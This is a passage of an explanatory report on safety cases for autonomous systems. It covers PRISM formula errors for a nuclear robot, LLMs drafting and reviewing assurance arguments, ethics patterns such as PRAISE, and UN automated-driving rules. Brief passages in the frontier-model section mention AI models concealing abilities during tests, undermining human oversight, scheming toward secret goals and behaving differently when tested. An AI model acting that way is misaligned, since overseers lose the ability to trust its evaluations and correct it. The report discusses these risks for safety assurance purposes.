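Here *rad* = 2 is a critical reading, *sw* = 2 is emergency mode, and *F* means "at some point". The formula is true if, with probability 1, the robot at some point has a critical reading and is in emergency mode. The formula therefore requires a critical reading to occur, while the description also holds on any patrol without one, because it concerns only what follows a critical reading.

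In the printed model, each move has at most a 2% chance of producing a critical reading, and the robot makes at most four moves. The chance of even one critical reading on a patrol is therefore no more than

$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 0.08$$

The formula requires a probability of 1, so it is false for this model however well the safety wrapper works. In a building with constant critical readings, even a wrapper that ignored the first nine and responded to the tenth would satisfy the formula.

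PRISM2GSN would carry such a mismatch straight into the safety case. If the goal takes its wording from the English description, the branch looks like this:

| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval mode |
| Context | The formula above |
| Solution | PRISM's result for the formula |

If the last row contained "true", the branch would appear to support a claim that the formula doesn't express. If it contained "false", the branch would cast doubt on a wrapper that may be working properly. In both cases the tool has copied the result correctly. A reviewer who reads only the goal and the solution won't see the error, and one who also opens the context has to know the notation to find it.

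A formula closer to the description is

$$P_{\geq 1}\,[\,G\,(rad = 2 \rightarrow F\,(sw = 2))\,]$$

where *G* means "always". It is true if every critical reading leads to emergency mode at some later point. The printed model fails this check as well, but for a reason that the engineers would want to know about. After a critical reading, both the wrapper and the navigation software can act, and PRISM picks between them at random. The robot is as likely to drive on to the next point as it is to stop. If it drives on, a new reading replaces the critical one, and the robot may never enter emergency mode. This is probably a side effect of a simplified model, since a real controller would react long before the robot reached the next point. The team also checked the wrapper's response to each reading separately in RoboChart. But somebody has to make that judgement and record it, and the original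 formula would never have raised the question.

Two more of the six formulas for the safety wrapper differ from their descriptions. The one about warning-level radiation and Caution mode has the same fault. The other is meant to guarantee that the operator never gives commands outside Patrol mode, but it relies on a variable that becomes true when the operator first gives a command and never resets. A proper command in Patrol mode therefore counts as a violation as soon as the robot enters Caution mode.

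Engineers can catch such mistakes by writing down a few histories before they run the checker. These should include one that the claim allows, such as a patrol with no critical radiation, and one that it forbids, such as a robot driving on after a critical reading. If the formula gives the wrong answer for either, it needs more work. Yan and colleagues describe FRET, a NASA program that automatically translates requirements written in restricted English into formulas. It also draws interactive diagrams of what the formulas mean, so that engineers can check that each formula means what they intended.

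### Who fetches the robot?

Even with the right formula for the goal about emergency mode, someone at the site may have to walk in and retrieve the robot. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, the robot halts in this mode and "awaits recovery or manual retrieval". It halts where the radiation has just exceeded the higher threshold, and nobody can drive it out by remote control because the wrapper ignores the operator's commands.

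The design is meant to prevent an operator from overriding a safety measure, but it may move the risk from a machine to a person. Suppose the robot has stopped where the radiation is 20 millisieverts an hour (an invented figure), and a worker needs 15 minutes to attach a cable and pull the robot clear. The worker would receive 5 millisieverts, a quarter of the 20 that British law normally allows a radiation worker in a year.

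The printed PRISM model doesn't include this worker. It has no step in which anybody retrieves the robot, so once the robot is in emergency mode partway through its route, it repeats the same state forever. One of the listed properties is the expected time the robot spends halted before the mission ends. Without retrieval, the mission may never end, so this expected time is infinite. That result would give an engineer good reason to ask about the recovery plan.

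The paper is also inconsistent about what emergency mode does. It describes the robot as halting in place, but a later discussion of what regulators expect calls the same mode "immediate withdrawal". A robot that withdraws might spread contamination along its route, while one that halts may need a rescue. A safety case for the site would have to state which behaviour the engineers verified. It would also need a goal for recovering the robot, with evidence about the crew, their equipment and the dose they would receive. The site might then prefer another design, such as one that lets the operator release the robot from emergency mode with a supervisor's permission. The engineers would have to repeat the verification for that version.

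### Language models as authors

A language model can draft the claims, strategy and formulas, which the earlier tools leave to people. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tested this on a wildfire-monitoring system with cameras and sensors. They gave a model a requirement from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and a short description of the product. The model searched the company's documents, refining its searches as it went, and wrote an assurance case.

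It produced 70 cases for seven requirements. Of their 356 evidence nodes, 307 (86%) cited a document. The researchers note that this percentage measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct. A node can cite a genuine test report that has nothing to do with the claim. The 49 nodes without a citation may also be useful, because they can show the company which documents it still has to write.

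The researchers also trained a smaller model to judge whether a piece of text supports the claim above it. The best version was right on 88% of 24 test items from an independent auditor's records. However, the product's owner considered only 42% of a sample of its judgements technically correct, and a large language model asked the same question accepted 25%. The exact figures mean little because the sample was small and the owner co-wrote the paper. But the owner and the language model also disagreed about the other versions, sometimes by more, so a company that relied on automated judges would not know which to believe.

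Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 earlier works and concluded that none had shown that using LLMs in this way works. Only eight described a test of effectiveness. Some of these tests asked a model questions about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), although the answers are in online manuals. Others asked it to reproduce published arguments that may have been in its training data. Those arguments were also small academic examples, which leave out much of what a real certification needs.

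Graydon and Lehman's deeper objection is that having a language model draft a safety argument saves little effort, because the slow part is thinking about what could go wrong. The person who used to write the argument now has the different task of supervising a machine, and nobody has measured how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman worry that engineers given a fluent draft may skip the thinking. They suggest comparing language models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common flaws, as well as with unaided people.

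Models have improved a great deal since that survey, so the objection about whether they can write a competent argument is weaker now. The objection about supervision is as strong as before, because better drafts are also more persuasive. For the nuclear robot, a model could easily write "trained staff will retrieve the robot safely" and cite the site's emergency plan, but an engineer would still have to check whether the plan covers a robot that ignores its operator.

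There is less evidence about translating requirements into logic. Yan and colleagues report that published attempts with language models reach only partial accuracy and cover simpler logics than the ones FDR and PRISM use here. Models do better at a related task, writing formal statements of what a piece of code needs and guarantees. In Galois' own test of a tool for C, described in *Escaping Isla Nublar*, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) annotated 28 of 31 functions on its first attempt and all but one within three.

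The model works from different information in the two tasks. The code already determines what a function does, and a verification tool can often detect an annotation that contradicts it. The meaning of a requirement such as "critical radiation always triggers emergency mode" depends only on what the people who wrote it intended. If a model translated it into the faulty formula above, PRISM would accept the formula without reporting an error.

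### Language models as critics

Language models can also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt an argument. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 defeaters that a model produced for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One defeater for the CERN case is that the argument relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam, so a fault in that system could go unnoticed.

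Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement was poor. For the "why" scores on the cruise control, they gave the same mark to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Because both gave mostly high marks, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and here it is

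$$\kappa = \frac{0.56 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx -0.02$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The highest of the six values was 0.442.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But they trained it on defeaters the two experts had agreed on, which are presumably the easier ones. The scores it gives also measure only how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds, so someone still has to examine the collider to find out whether it really depends on a single monitor. The program may be useful for filtering out vague suggestions before an expert reviews the rest.

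*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) likewise finds the approach promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. Graydon and Lehman add that some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ordinary hazards that a proper safety analysis should already have found. If so, a team should ask whether the model adds to that analysis or repeats it.

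Reviewing a finished argument is a broader task. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four human-written assurance cases, including one for a painkiller pump and one for part of a driverless car. The models had to look for unclear links, structural errors, ambiguous wording and weak reasoning. They wrote 960 reviews in all and scored each case from 1 (correct) to 5 (completely flawed).

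The models disagreed about individual cases, although their average scores all lay between 2.5 and 3.75. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A developer who submitted the same case to two of these models could easily have received opposite advice about what to fix.

The four models' written comments were more useful than their scores. DeepSeek-R1, for example, pointed out that the pump's safety case had no evidence for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with, and suggested adding test results or clinical data. With detailed instructions, all four usually described problems clearly. But they sometimes referred to nodes that did not exist, or missed duplicate labels they had been told to list. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers still have to refine the results. One of the researchers rated all the reviews, so the ratings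 depend largely on one person's opinion.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. An ordinary program can also find duplicate labels and missing nodes. But better models won't settle the disagreement between the two safety experts, because the experts were supposed to provide the right answers.

A company could have one model draft the argument, propose the doubts and review the result, but it would need to guard against blind spots shared by all three steps. If the model leaves the recovery crew out of the argument for the nuclear robot, it may also miss that omission when it checks for flaws. A short conversation with someone who has retrieved equipment from a contaminated room would be a more independent check.

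### What the site still has to supply

For the nuclear robot, each method would save the engineers different work and leave different questions for the people who know the site:

| Method | What it would generate | What people would still supply about the setting |
|---|---|---|
| AdvoCATE with AutoCert | An argument that the generated code has certain formal properties | Whether the sensor readings that the code relies on are accurate in that building |
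| Isabelle/SACM | An error wherever the argument cites a missing or broken proof | Whether the English claims about staff and procedures are true |
| The method of Yan and colleagues | An assertion, a result and an evidence node for each requirement | The requirements themselves, including any about recovery |
| PRISM2GSN | A goal for each formula, with PRISM's result | Measured radiation levels, a recovery step in the model, and a claim that matches each formula |
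| Language models | Draft claims, possible doubts and review comments | Up-to-date site documents, and workers who can say whether the draft describes what they do |

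## What must the argument say about the people and institutions around the system?

The nuclear robot's safety case needs a goal about the crew who retrieve the robot, but an engineer cannot use a verification tool to find where that goal belongs or which other goals about people are missing. Researchers at the University of York have written templates for this, called argument patterns. A pattern contains the claims that every argument of a certain kind needs, with blanks for the system, its hazards and the evidence. York's broadest pattern is the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument of Habli and colleagues, which combines three older patterns covering ethics, the safety of the whole system, and machine learning.

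### The BIG argument from the top down

The top-level argument is an ethics argument, whose conclusion is that using the system is ethically acceptable. One or more system safety arguments support it, each covering a complete system, including its staff and procedures. For example, an AI navigation service for aircraft might need one argument for the ground equipment and another for the airborne equipment. The next level down contains arguments about the AI models inside each system, such as a network that recognises pedestrians or a large language model.

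Ethics comes above safety because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing it against benefits, privacy and fairness. The ethics argument also affects safety directly. If a nurse has no real power to overrule a machine, a system argument that relies on the nurse's oversight fails.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the links between the levels with a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians know that a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The first version of the program recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in only 3% of the same cases. The researchers retrained it with a penalty for large changes, and the figure fell to 8%. Someone looking only at the model might not have known that the penalty was needed.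 The people responsible for the levels above have to decide whether 8% is low enough.

### PRAISE and its justice argument

The ethics argument follows a pattern called PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance). *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. The pattern's top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable for a stated purpose in a stated context. Porter and colleagues define "ethically acceptable" to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system, an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection is reasonable in this sense only if the person making it is looking for terms that others with the same aim could accept, and not just for an advantage.

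The team first fills in three tables, one for each of three principles borrowed from medical ethics:

| Principle | What the team records for each group | Robo-taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Benefits, how likely they are and how much they matter | Passengers travel more cheaply |
| Non-maleficence | Risks that remain after the engineers have reduced them | The cameras film residents |
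| Respect for human autonomy | Limits on people's control over the system and over their own choices | A lone passenger at night cannot stop the taxi picking up a drunken stag party |

The argument needs evidence for the benefits as well as the risks. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". A further principle, transparency, requires the team to give people enough information to judge all these claims.

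The team then uses the tables in the justice argument to support the claim that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are distributed equitably. Supporting this claim requires the team to do three things.

The team must remove unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that gains very little must receive compensation. In the robo-taxi example, pedestrians must benefit from the service, and so must the taxi drivers whose jobs it threatens. No one who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. If the team can't achieve this, Porter and colleagues think nobody should deploy the system.

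The team also has to show that the system does not entrench inequalities. Robo-taxis might be convenient for most passengers but inaccessible to people with disabilities, or they might force low-income residents to travel further to find affordable transport.

Finally, the team and the people affected, or representatives they trust, have to agree on the distribution that remains. They use reflective equilibrium, a procedure made famous by the philosopher John Rawls. They go back and forth between ethical principles, their judgements about the case, and the technical, legal and financial facts, proposing changes until everyone can accept the result. For the robo-taxis, residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse. Porter and colleagues want an independent person present, such as an ethicist, because the richest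 and most powerful participants could otherwise dominate.

A conventional safety target can miss what the justice argument is meant to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that robo-taxis change a city's yearly road injuries like this:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Total injuries fall by 30%, so the service would meet a target of 25% fewer injuries. But pedestrians suffer a quarter more injuries, and those who never take a taxi may not benefit from the service at all. The company could slow the taxis near crossings, which would make passengers' trips longer.

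### Dora, the telephone assistant

Dora is a program that holds routine phone conversations with hospital patients in place of a clinician, mainly to check on them after cataract surgery. The hospital sends a list of patients to the developer, Ufonia. Dora calls them, and the hospital learns which of them may need to see a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first case study of PRAISE on a real system. At the time, 12 trusts in Britain's National Health Service had commissioned Dora.

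There was already good evidence that Dora worked. Researchers had compared its recommendations with those of an eye specialist who did not know what Dora had decided. Dora flagged 94% of the patients whom the specialist would have flagged (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of the others (its specificity). In routine use, 742 of 1,015 patients answered and completed the call, and 60% of those 742 no longer needed an appointment. In a separate survey, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave a median score of 9 out of 10 for willingness to recommend Dora.

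The PRAISE study consisted of four workshops on different parts of the pattern. The participants were mainly the paper's authors, half of whom worked for Ufonia. They concluded that every group they considered stood to benefit, and that the developer and the hospitals had dealt adequately with many of the risks to patients.

Kaas and colleagues had not expected the risks to frontline clinicians to be so prominent. A hospital or trust decides to use Dora, and individual clinicians have little say. Dora saves so much work because it can call all 80 patients on a list at the same time, but this also leaves clinicians little chance to intervene once the list has gone to Ufonia. If a clinician follows a bad recommendation or ignores a good one, it is unclear who is liable. They warn that clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who take the blame for a machine they barely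 control.

Clinicians may also burn out faster if Dora handles the easy patients and leaves them the difficult ones. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients really need to see a clinician (an invented figure). With the sensitivity and specificity above, Dora would flag

$$0.94 \times 300 + 0.14 \times 700 = 282 + 98 = 380$$

patients. The clinicians would have 380 consultations instead of 1,000, but about three-quarters of those patients would have a genuine problem, compared with three in ten before. Dora would also clear 18 patients who needed help. In some of Dora's services a clinician reviews every outcome, and a safety case might rely on that person to find the 18 among 620 cleared patients. It would need evidence that they can.

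Patients who don't speak English or who have cognitive impairments may be unable to use Dora. However, one cataract service reduced its average follow-up time from six weeks to a target of three or four after introducing Dora, so these patients may still benefit from the time it frees. Some patients felt that an automated call removed human prejudice from the conversation. Others may change the way they speak so that Dora understands them.

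The workshops also produced suggestions. Hospitals could let patients choose a human caller or give them a number to ring, and could clarify who is responsible for what. The hospitals or Ufonia could reinvest some of their gains in staff. These were interim results, and Kaas and colleagues do not report whether anyone adopted the suggestions or whether they helped. *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, a guidance page from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, uses the study as its example of the pattern in action. The study shows that the pattern can direct a team's attention to people it might have overlooked. It is much weaker evidence that Dora is ethically acceptable, because the researchers still planned to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators, among others.

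### What counts as evidence of fairness?

A fair distribution is harder to measure than a braking distance, and Porter and colleagues consider this the main practical limitation of PRAISE. Researchers have not settled how to measure non-financial benefits, non-physical harms or limits on autonomy, or how much of each is tolerable. There may also be no data from before the system was introduced. Kaas and colleagues add that these effects have no common scale. For example, an assessor cannot subtract a trainee's lost practice from a patient's shorter wait.

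Porter and colleagues reply that a team can record the uncertainty in the three tables and consider it when deliberating. Recording it is better than hiding it, but the claim of fairness then depends heavily on the deliberation, so the safety case needs evidence about who took part and what they could change. Because Scanlon's test is hypothetical, engineers could in principle apply it on behalf of absent patients, but they may not know what those patients would object to.

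Some narrower claims can be measured. A hospital could use its appointment records to check whether patients who can't use Dora now wait longer than they did before. If they do, they would have a reasonable objection, but finding no increase would not prove that the service is fair.

Munn criticizes ethical principles for AI more generally as meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. Porter and colleagues answer that their pattern defines its terms, has a place for trade-offs and can include detailed engineering work such as checking training data. They expect regulation to provide enforcement, but until it does, a company can fill in the pattern's tables and then ignore them.

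### SACE and the place of a proof

The system safety argument follows *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so engineers have to define it themselves, and the ethics level of the BIG argument is the natural place to do so. They then argue that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and remains safe outside it.

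The operating context covers what the system does by itself, where it operates and which situations it may encounter. Its description must be detailed enough to show differences that affect safety. For a driverless shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, for example, Hawkins and colleagues treat children and adults as separate elements, because "people" is too vague.

Inside the context, engineers identify hazardous situations and derive safety requirements from them, first for the whole system and then for its parts. Hawkins and colleagues attach a proof to one of these requirements through four claims, shown here for the medicine robot on the hospital ward:

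| Claim in SACE | What it means for the ward robot |
|---|---|
| The proof shows that the formal property holds in the model | The modelled robot always stops before an approaching person reaches it |
| The property captures the intent of the requirement | Stopping in time is what the hospital means by protecting people on the ward |
| The model represents the system and its environment well enough | The brakes work as modelled, and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
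| The team carried out the analysis in a trustworthy way | Competent people used sound tools on the right version |

The claim about the model covers both the brakes and the visitors, and Hawkins and colleagues cite the engineers' verification plan as evidence for the whole claim. The plan can record why the engineers chose 1.6 m/s, but it can't show that the figure is right. A safety case that depends on people's behaviour would be clearer with separate claims about the machine and the people, each with its own evidence. SACE also advises caution with formal methods for autonomous systems and recommends combining them with testing.

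For operation outside the context, the engineers have to show that the system notices when it is leaving, that it has a strategy for reducing the danger, and that it is safe while crossing the boundary. The strategy is often to hand control to a person. SACE mentions a result in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to regain steady steering of an automated car. At 30 m/s the car travels

$$30 \times 35 = 1{,}050 \text{ metres}$$

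in that time. A model checker might prove that the car always asks for help 500 metres before a fog bank, and the driver would still be unsteady on reaching it.

Besides the problem of speed, people are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them, and they lose skills they seldom use, yet a handover usually comes at a difficult moment. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a person who misunderstands what the system is doing may take over when it is behaving safely. People may even be confused about who is in control. This could happen many times in one voyage if an autonomous ship hands the helm to its crew whenever the channel narrows and takes it back when the channel widens. If a safety case includes the claim that the crew will take over, it needs evidence from trials with crews as bored and out of practice as real ones.

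SACE also requires a record of which risks each group is prepared to bear. The people who accept a risk are often not the ones who bear it. Car engineers, for example, decide what is acceptable for passengers and other road users. Recording the decision makes it easier to challenge, but pedestrians still haven't agreed to the risk. The justice argument in PRAISE is meant to address this problem.

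### Can anyone judge a model before knowing its setting?

The AI models are at the bottom of the BIG argument. A model that only recognises pedestrians has an obvious setting, but the developer of a large language model usually has to decide whether to release it before knowing whether it will be used in, for example, a hospital, a bank or a toy.

Many safety cases for the most advanced models therefore start from what the model can do. In a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues, a developer argues that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths.

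This approach is reasonable because some behaviour is worrying in any setting, such as concealing abilities during a test or undermining human oversight. A flaw in one popular model can also affect every product that uses it, so it makes sense to look for it before release.

Habli and colleagues accept that developers need to check for dangerous capabilities, but argue that safety depends on the setting. Descriptions of these capabilities, they say, often implicitly include a setting. One of Google DeepMind's examples is a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. This would cause harm only if a non-expert wanted to hurt people and could get the necessary materials. Habli and colleagues want developers to show with high confidence that a model lacks such behaviour, but not to call it "safe" until somebody knows where it will be used.

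In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more to the timing of safety work. They argue that developers tend to test a finished model and call it safe to deploy because they have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the safety argument. They also ask why a badly specified goal should count as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Like some critics of guaranteed safe AI, they doubt that formal methods can cope with large neural networks. Engineers who want a proof may therefore do better to verify the ordinary software around the model, such as the part that passes flagged patients to a clinician.

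The two sides are closer than they seem, since the definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues quote from Clymer and colleagues refers to deploying a system in "a particular setting". They disagree largely because they have different decisions in mind. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't examine every hospital that might buy it. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know more than that it can't help build a weapon, because it could still tell a cataract patient that worsening pain is normal. But the hospital can't easily find out for itself whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

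The obvious solution is for the developer to supply one part of the argument and the customer the rest. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, explored this with a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, and could start from a safety case on scheming that Google DeepMind had published. But they found that developers do not generally supply safety cases for the models they sell, although customers would benefit from them. A customer without one has to leave that part of the argument as an assumption.

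### Separate arguments about the vehicle and its maker

Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, divide the argument differently. They work on automated vehicles, and their team includes people from a truck manufacturer and a certification company. They took eight requirements for the structure of a safety argument from earlier literature, and added two from their own experience of writing and assessing such arguments. The result has five main parts:

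- The product argument shows that the vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable.
- The process argument shows that the organisation is capable of developing and maintaining a safe vehicle, and it covers staff training and safety culture.
- The compliance argument covers the law. A companion argument covers voluntary standards, including why the company chose those standards and not others.
- The context argument explains the vehicle, its operation and the company's terms to outsiders.
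- The soundness argument explains how the team looked for weaknesses in its own reasoning, for example through independent reviews.

The people who write a safety case know many things they never write down, and an outside assessor may misread a claim without them. The context argument addresses this problem, which the York patterns treat only briefly. The process argument also gives the company its own place in the safety case, where a reviewer should find out, for example, if the company has cut its maintenance staff.

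Loba and colleagues offer no equivalent of the justice argument, but they set two kinds of risk limit, one for the vehicle's overall performance and one for particular scenarios. The robo-taxis in the table of injuries would pass an overall limit of 75 injuries a year. A limit for pedestrian crossings could expose the problem, but only if someone thought to set one. The researchers plan to study how society should trade physical harm against mobility, since slower vehicles are safer but get people to fewer places.

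### What the argument has to contain

Together, these patterns and studies suggest seven things that a safety case should state about the setting. The examples are invented ones for the care robot:

| Required content | Example for the care robot |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The argument covers the robot and its emergency calls, and names the care provider that has to answer them. |
| Affected people | They include the user, her family, the care workers and the neighbour whom the camera films. |
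| Human roles, with evidence that people can perform them | Timed drills, including some at night, show that a care worker with a key can reach the flat within 20 minutes. |
| Norms, and who settled them | Users, carers and a clinician agreed how long the robot waits after a refusal, and the SLEEC rule records the result. |
| Distribution of risk | The user gets help sooner but may suffer if the robot misses a fall, while the neighbour loses privacy and gains nothing, so the robot deletes the footage of visitors. |
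| Each proof, with its assumptions | The software places a call within four minutes of a fall, provided that the camera detects the fall, the user does not refuse help and the robot is switched on. |
| Who may stop the system | The user may switch the robot off at any time, and the care provider then telephones her twice a day. |

The list of affected people has no natural end. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include the workers who label training images, the miners who dig up the minerals for the hardware, and future generations. A team has to stop somewhere, and should explain where and why so that readers can disagree with the choice.

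Under PRAISE, people with the right to stop the system need a stop button and the time, knowledge and skill to use it. If they can't intervene safely, the machine must be able to stop safely by itself. In the nuclear store, the operator cannot release the robot from emergency mode, so whoever writes the safety case would have to specify who can.

The entries also have to be consistent with each other. The care robot's proof assumes that the robot is on, but the user has the right to switch it off. If she switches it off at nine in the evening and falls at ten, the robot will not call anyone, and the care provider may not find out until its next call in the morning. The provider could call more often, or offer her a pendant alarm for the hours when the robot is off. If she does not want either, the safety case has to state the remaining risk and show that she understands it.

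## What do regulators require of such arguments?

The writer of a care robot's safety case may include the neighbour and the night-shift care worker because it is good practice. For driverless vehicles, some of this good practice is becoming law. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, both of which require the manufacturer to submit a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first international regulation of fully driverless systems.

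### The two UN regulations

The forum adopted two texts because its members have signed two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 sets the conditions for approving an automated driving system, and falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

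A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth object, it will come into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global technical regulation depends on each country's own lawmaking. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, a country that cannot adopt such a text must explain why in writing.

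The two texts have much the same content. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the draft's requirements as a safety management system, credible testing, a safety case, a data recorder and monitoring of vehicles in use. It found no numerical performance thresholds. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations.

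### What the safety case must contain

The manufacturer has to use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. According to Sidley, the manufacturer also has to describe the operational design domain, including other road users and traffic as well as roads, weather and light.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by a company that sells testing software, quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 on test evidence. They require the manufacturer to explain:

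- how it found its test scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the vehicle's own parts
- how it chose among them, including scenarios in which the vehicle has to give up the journey and reach a safer state
- which metrics and targets it used to decide that the tests cover the operational design domain and its boundaries
- how simulations, test tracks and public roads together provide enough coverage to support its claims.

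Foretellix points out that an assessor can reject a safety case if the tests do not give "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions. But coverage depends on how the manufacturer categorizes those conditions. Suppose it lists 4 kinds of weather, 3 levels of light, 5 types of road and 6 kinds of road user, which makes 360 combinations. If it never tests wheelchair users in the dark, it misses 20 of them and can still report 94% coverage. If it leaves wheelchair users off the list, only 300 combinations remain, and it can report 100%. An assessor therefore has to examine the list as well as the percentage.

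The assessment rules also have gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper from September 2026, which found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching instruction for the assessor, and instructions with no matching requirement. The paper proposes several remedies, including rewriting or removing the assessment section.

### Auditing the manufacturer

A safety management system is a company's set of processes for managing safety, from a vehicle's development until after its sale. The UN rules require periodic independent audits of the system, internal and external. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs explains what the approval authority should look for. The company's safety policy must cover who is responsible for safety, how management shows its commitment, and how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety. People whose decisions affect safety need suitable qualifications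 and experience.

One set of proposed changes, whose stated purpose was to streamline the text, would have weakened this guidance. The earlier wording referred to "effective" communication channels and to competence that the company actively develops through structured training. The proposed wording refers only to the existence of channels and training plans. An auditor who checks only that a hotline exists could miss that nobody dares to use it. Interviews with test drivers and maintenance staff would be better evidence, since they know whether anyone acts on their reports.

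### Users, other road users and remote staff

Some of the UN requirements concern the person inside the vehicle. The system must immediately tell users whether their attempt to switch it on has succeeded. If it hands control back, the user has to be "suitably engaged". The adopted text's criteria for this include where the user is looking and whether they are touching the steering wheel.

A person can hold the wheel and look ahead without having understood the traffic. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the user should also have to respond appropriately to the handover. If the user doesn't do so in time, the vehicle would keep control and bring itself to a safer state. They also want the vehicle to suspend any entertainment it has provided during automated driving when the handover begins. These proposals are for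 a second phase of the rules, so a safety case written for the first version could comply with that version and still rely on a distracted driver.

The drafters also left remote assistance for later. A British paper for the second phase distinguishes staff who give the vehicle information from staff who drive it remotely, and suggests that new rules might cover what the vehicle does when expected help does not arrive. Until such rules exist, manufacturers must decide how their safety arguments should address a remote operator who is handling too many vehicles.

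The definition of "other road user" is unsettled. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that it include animals. The draft already described animal behaviour as specifically as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, but some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question.

### Is there a place for formal proof?

The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes do not mention formal proof, and neither does Sidley's analysis. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) does not mention it either, and describes the rules as technology-neutral. Formal proof therefore seems to be optional.

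Gardner explains that no single method of validation is sufficient. A manufacturer could cite a proof for one claim, for example that the vehicle always starts slowing within a second of losing a sensor, but would still have to test the vehicle. It is less clear whether a proof could count towards coverage, because the paragraph on combined coverage refers to virtual, track and real-world tests. An assessor might not accept a model checker's result as a test, even though the checker's search is exhaustive.

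Engineers will be able to prove little about some vehicles. A Japanese paper for the second phase discusses systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It says that it is hard to see how such a model decides, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Engineers could still verify the ordinary software around the model.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

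The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published on 17 June, explains that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 a vehicle will need authorisation to drive itself on British roads, as well as approval under the UN rules. The minister who decides on authorisation must consider a Statement of Safety Principles, and the paper includes a draft.

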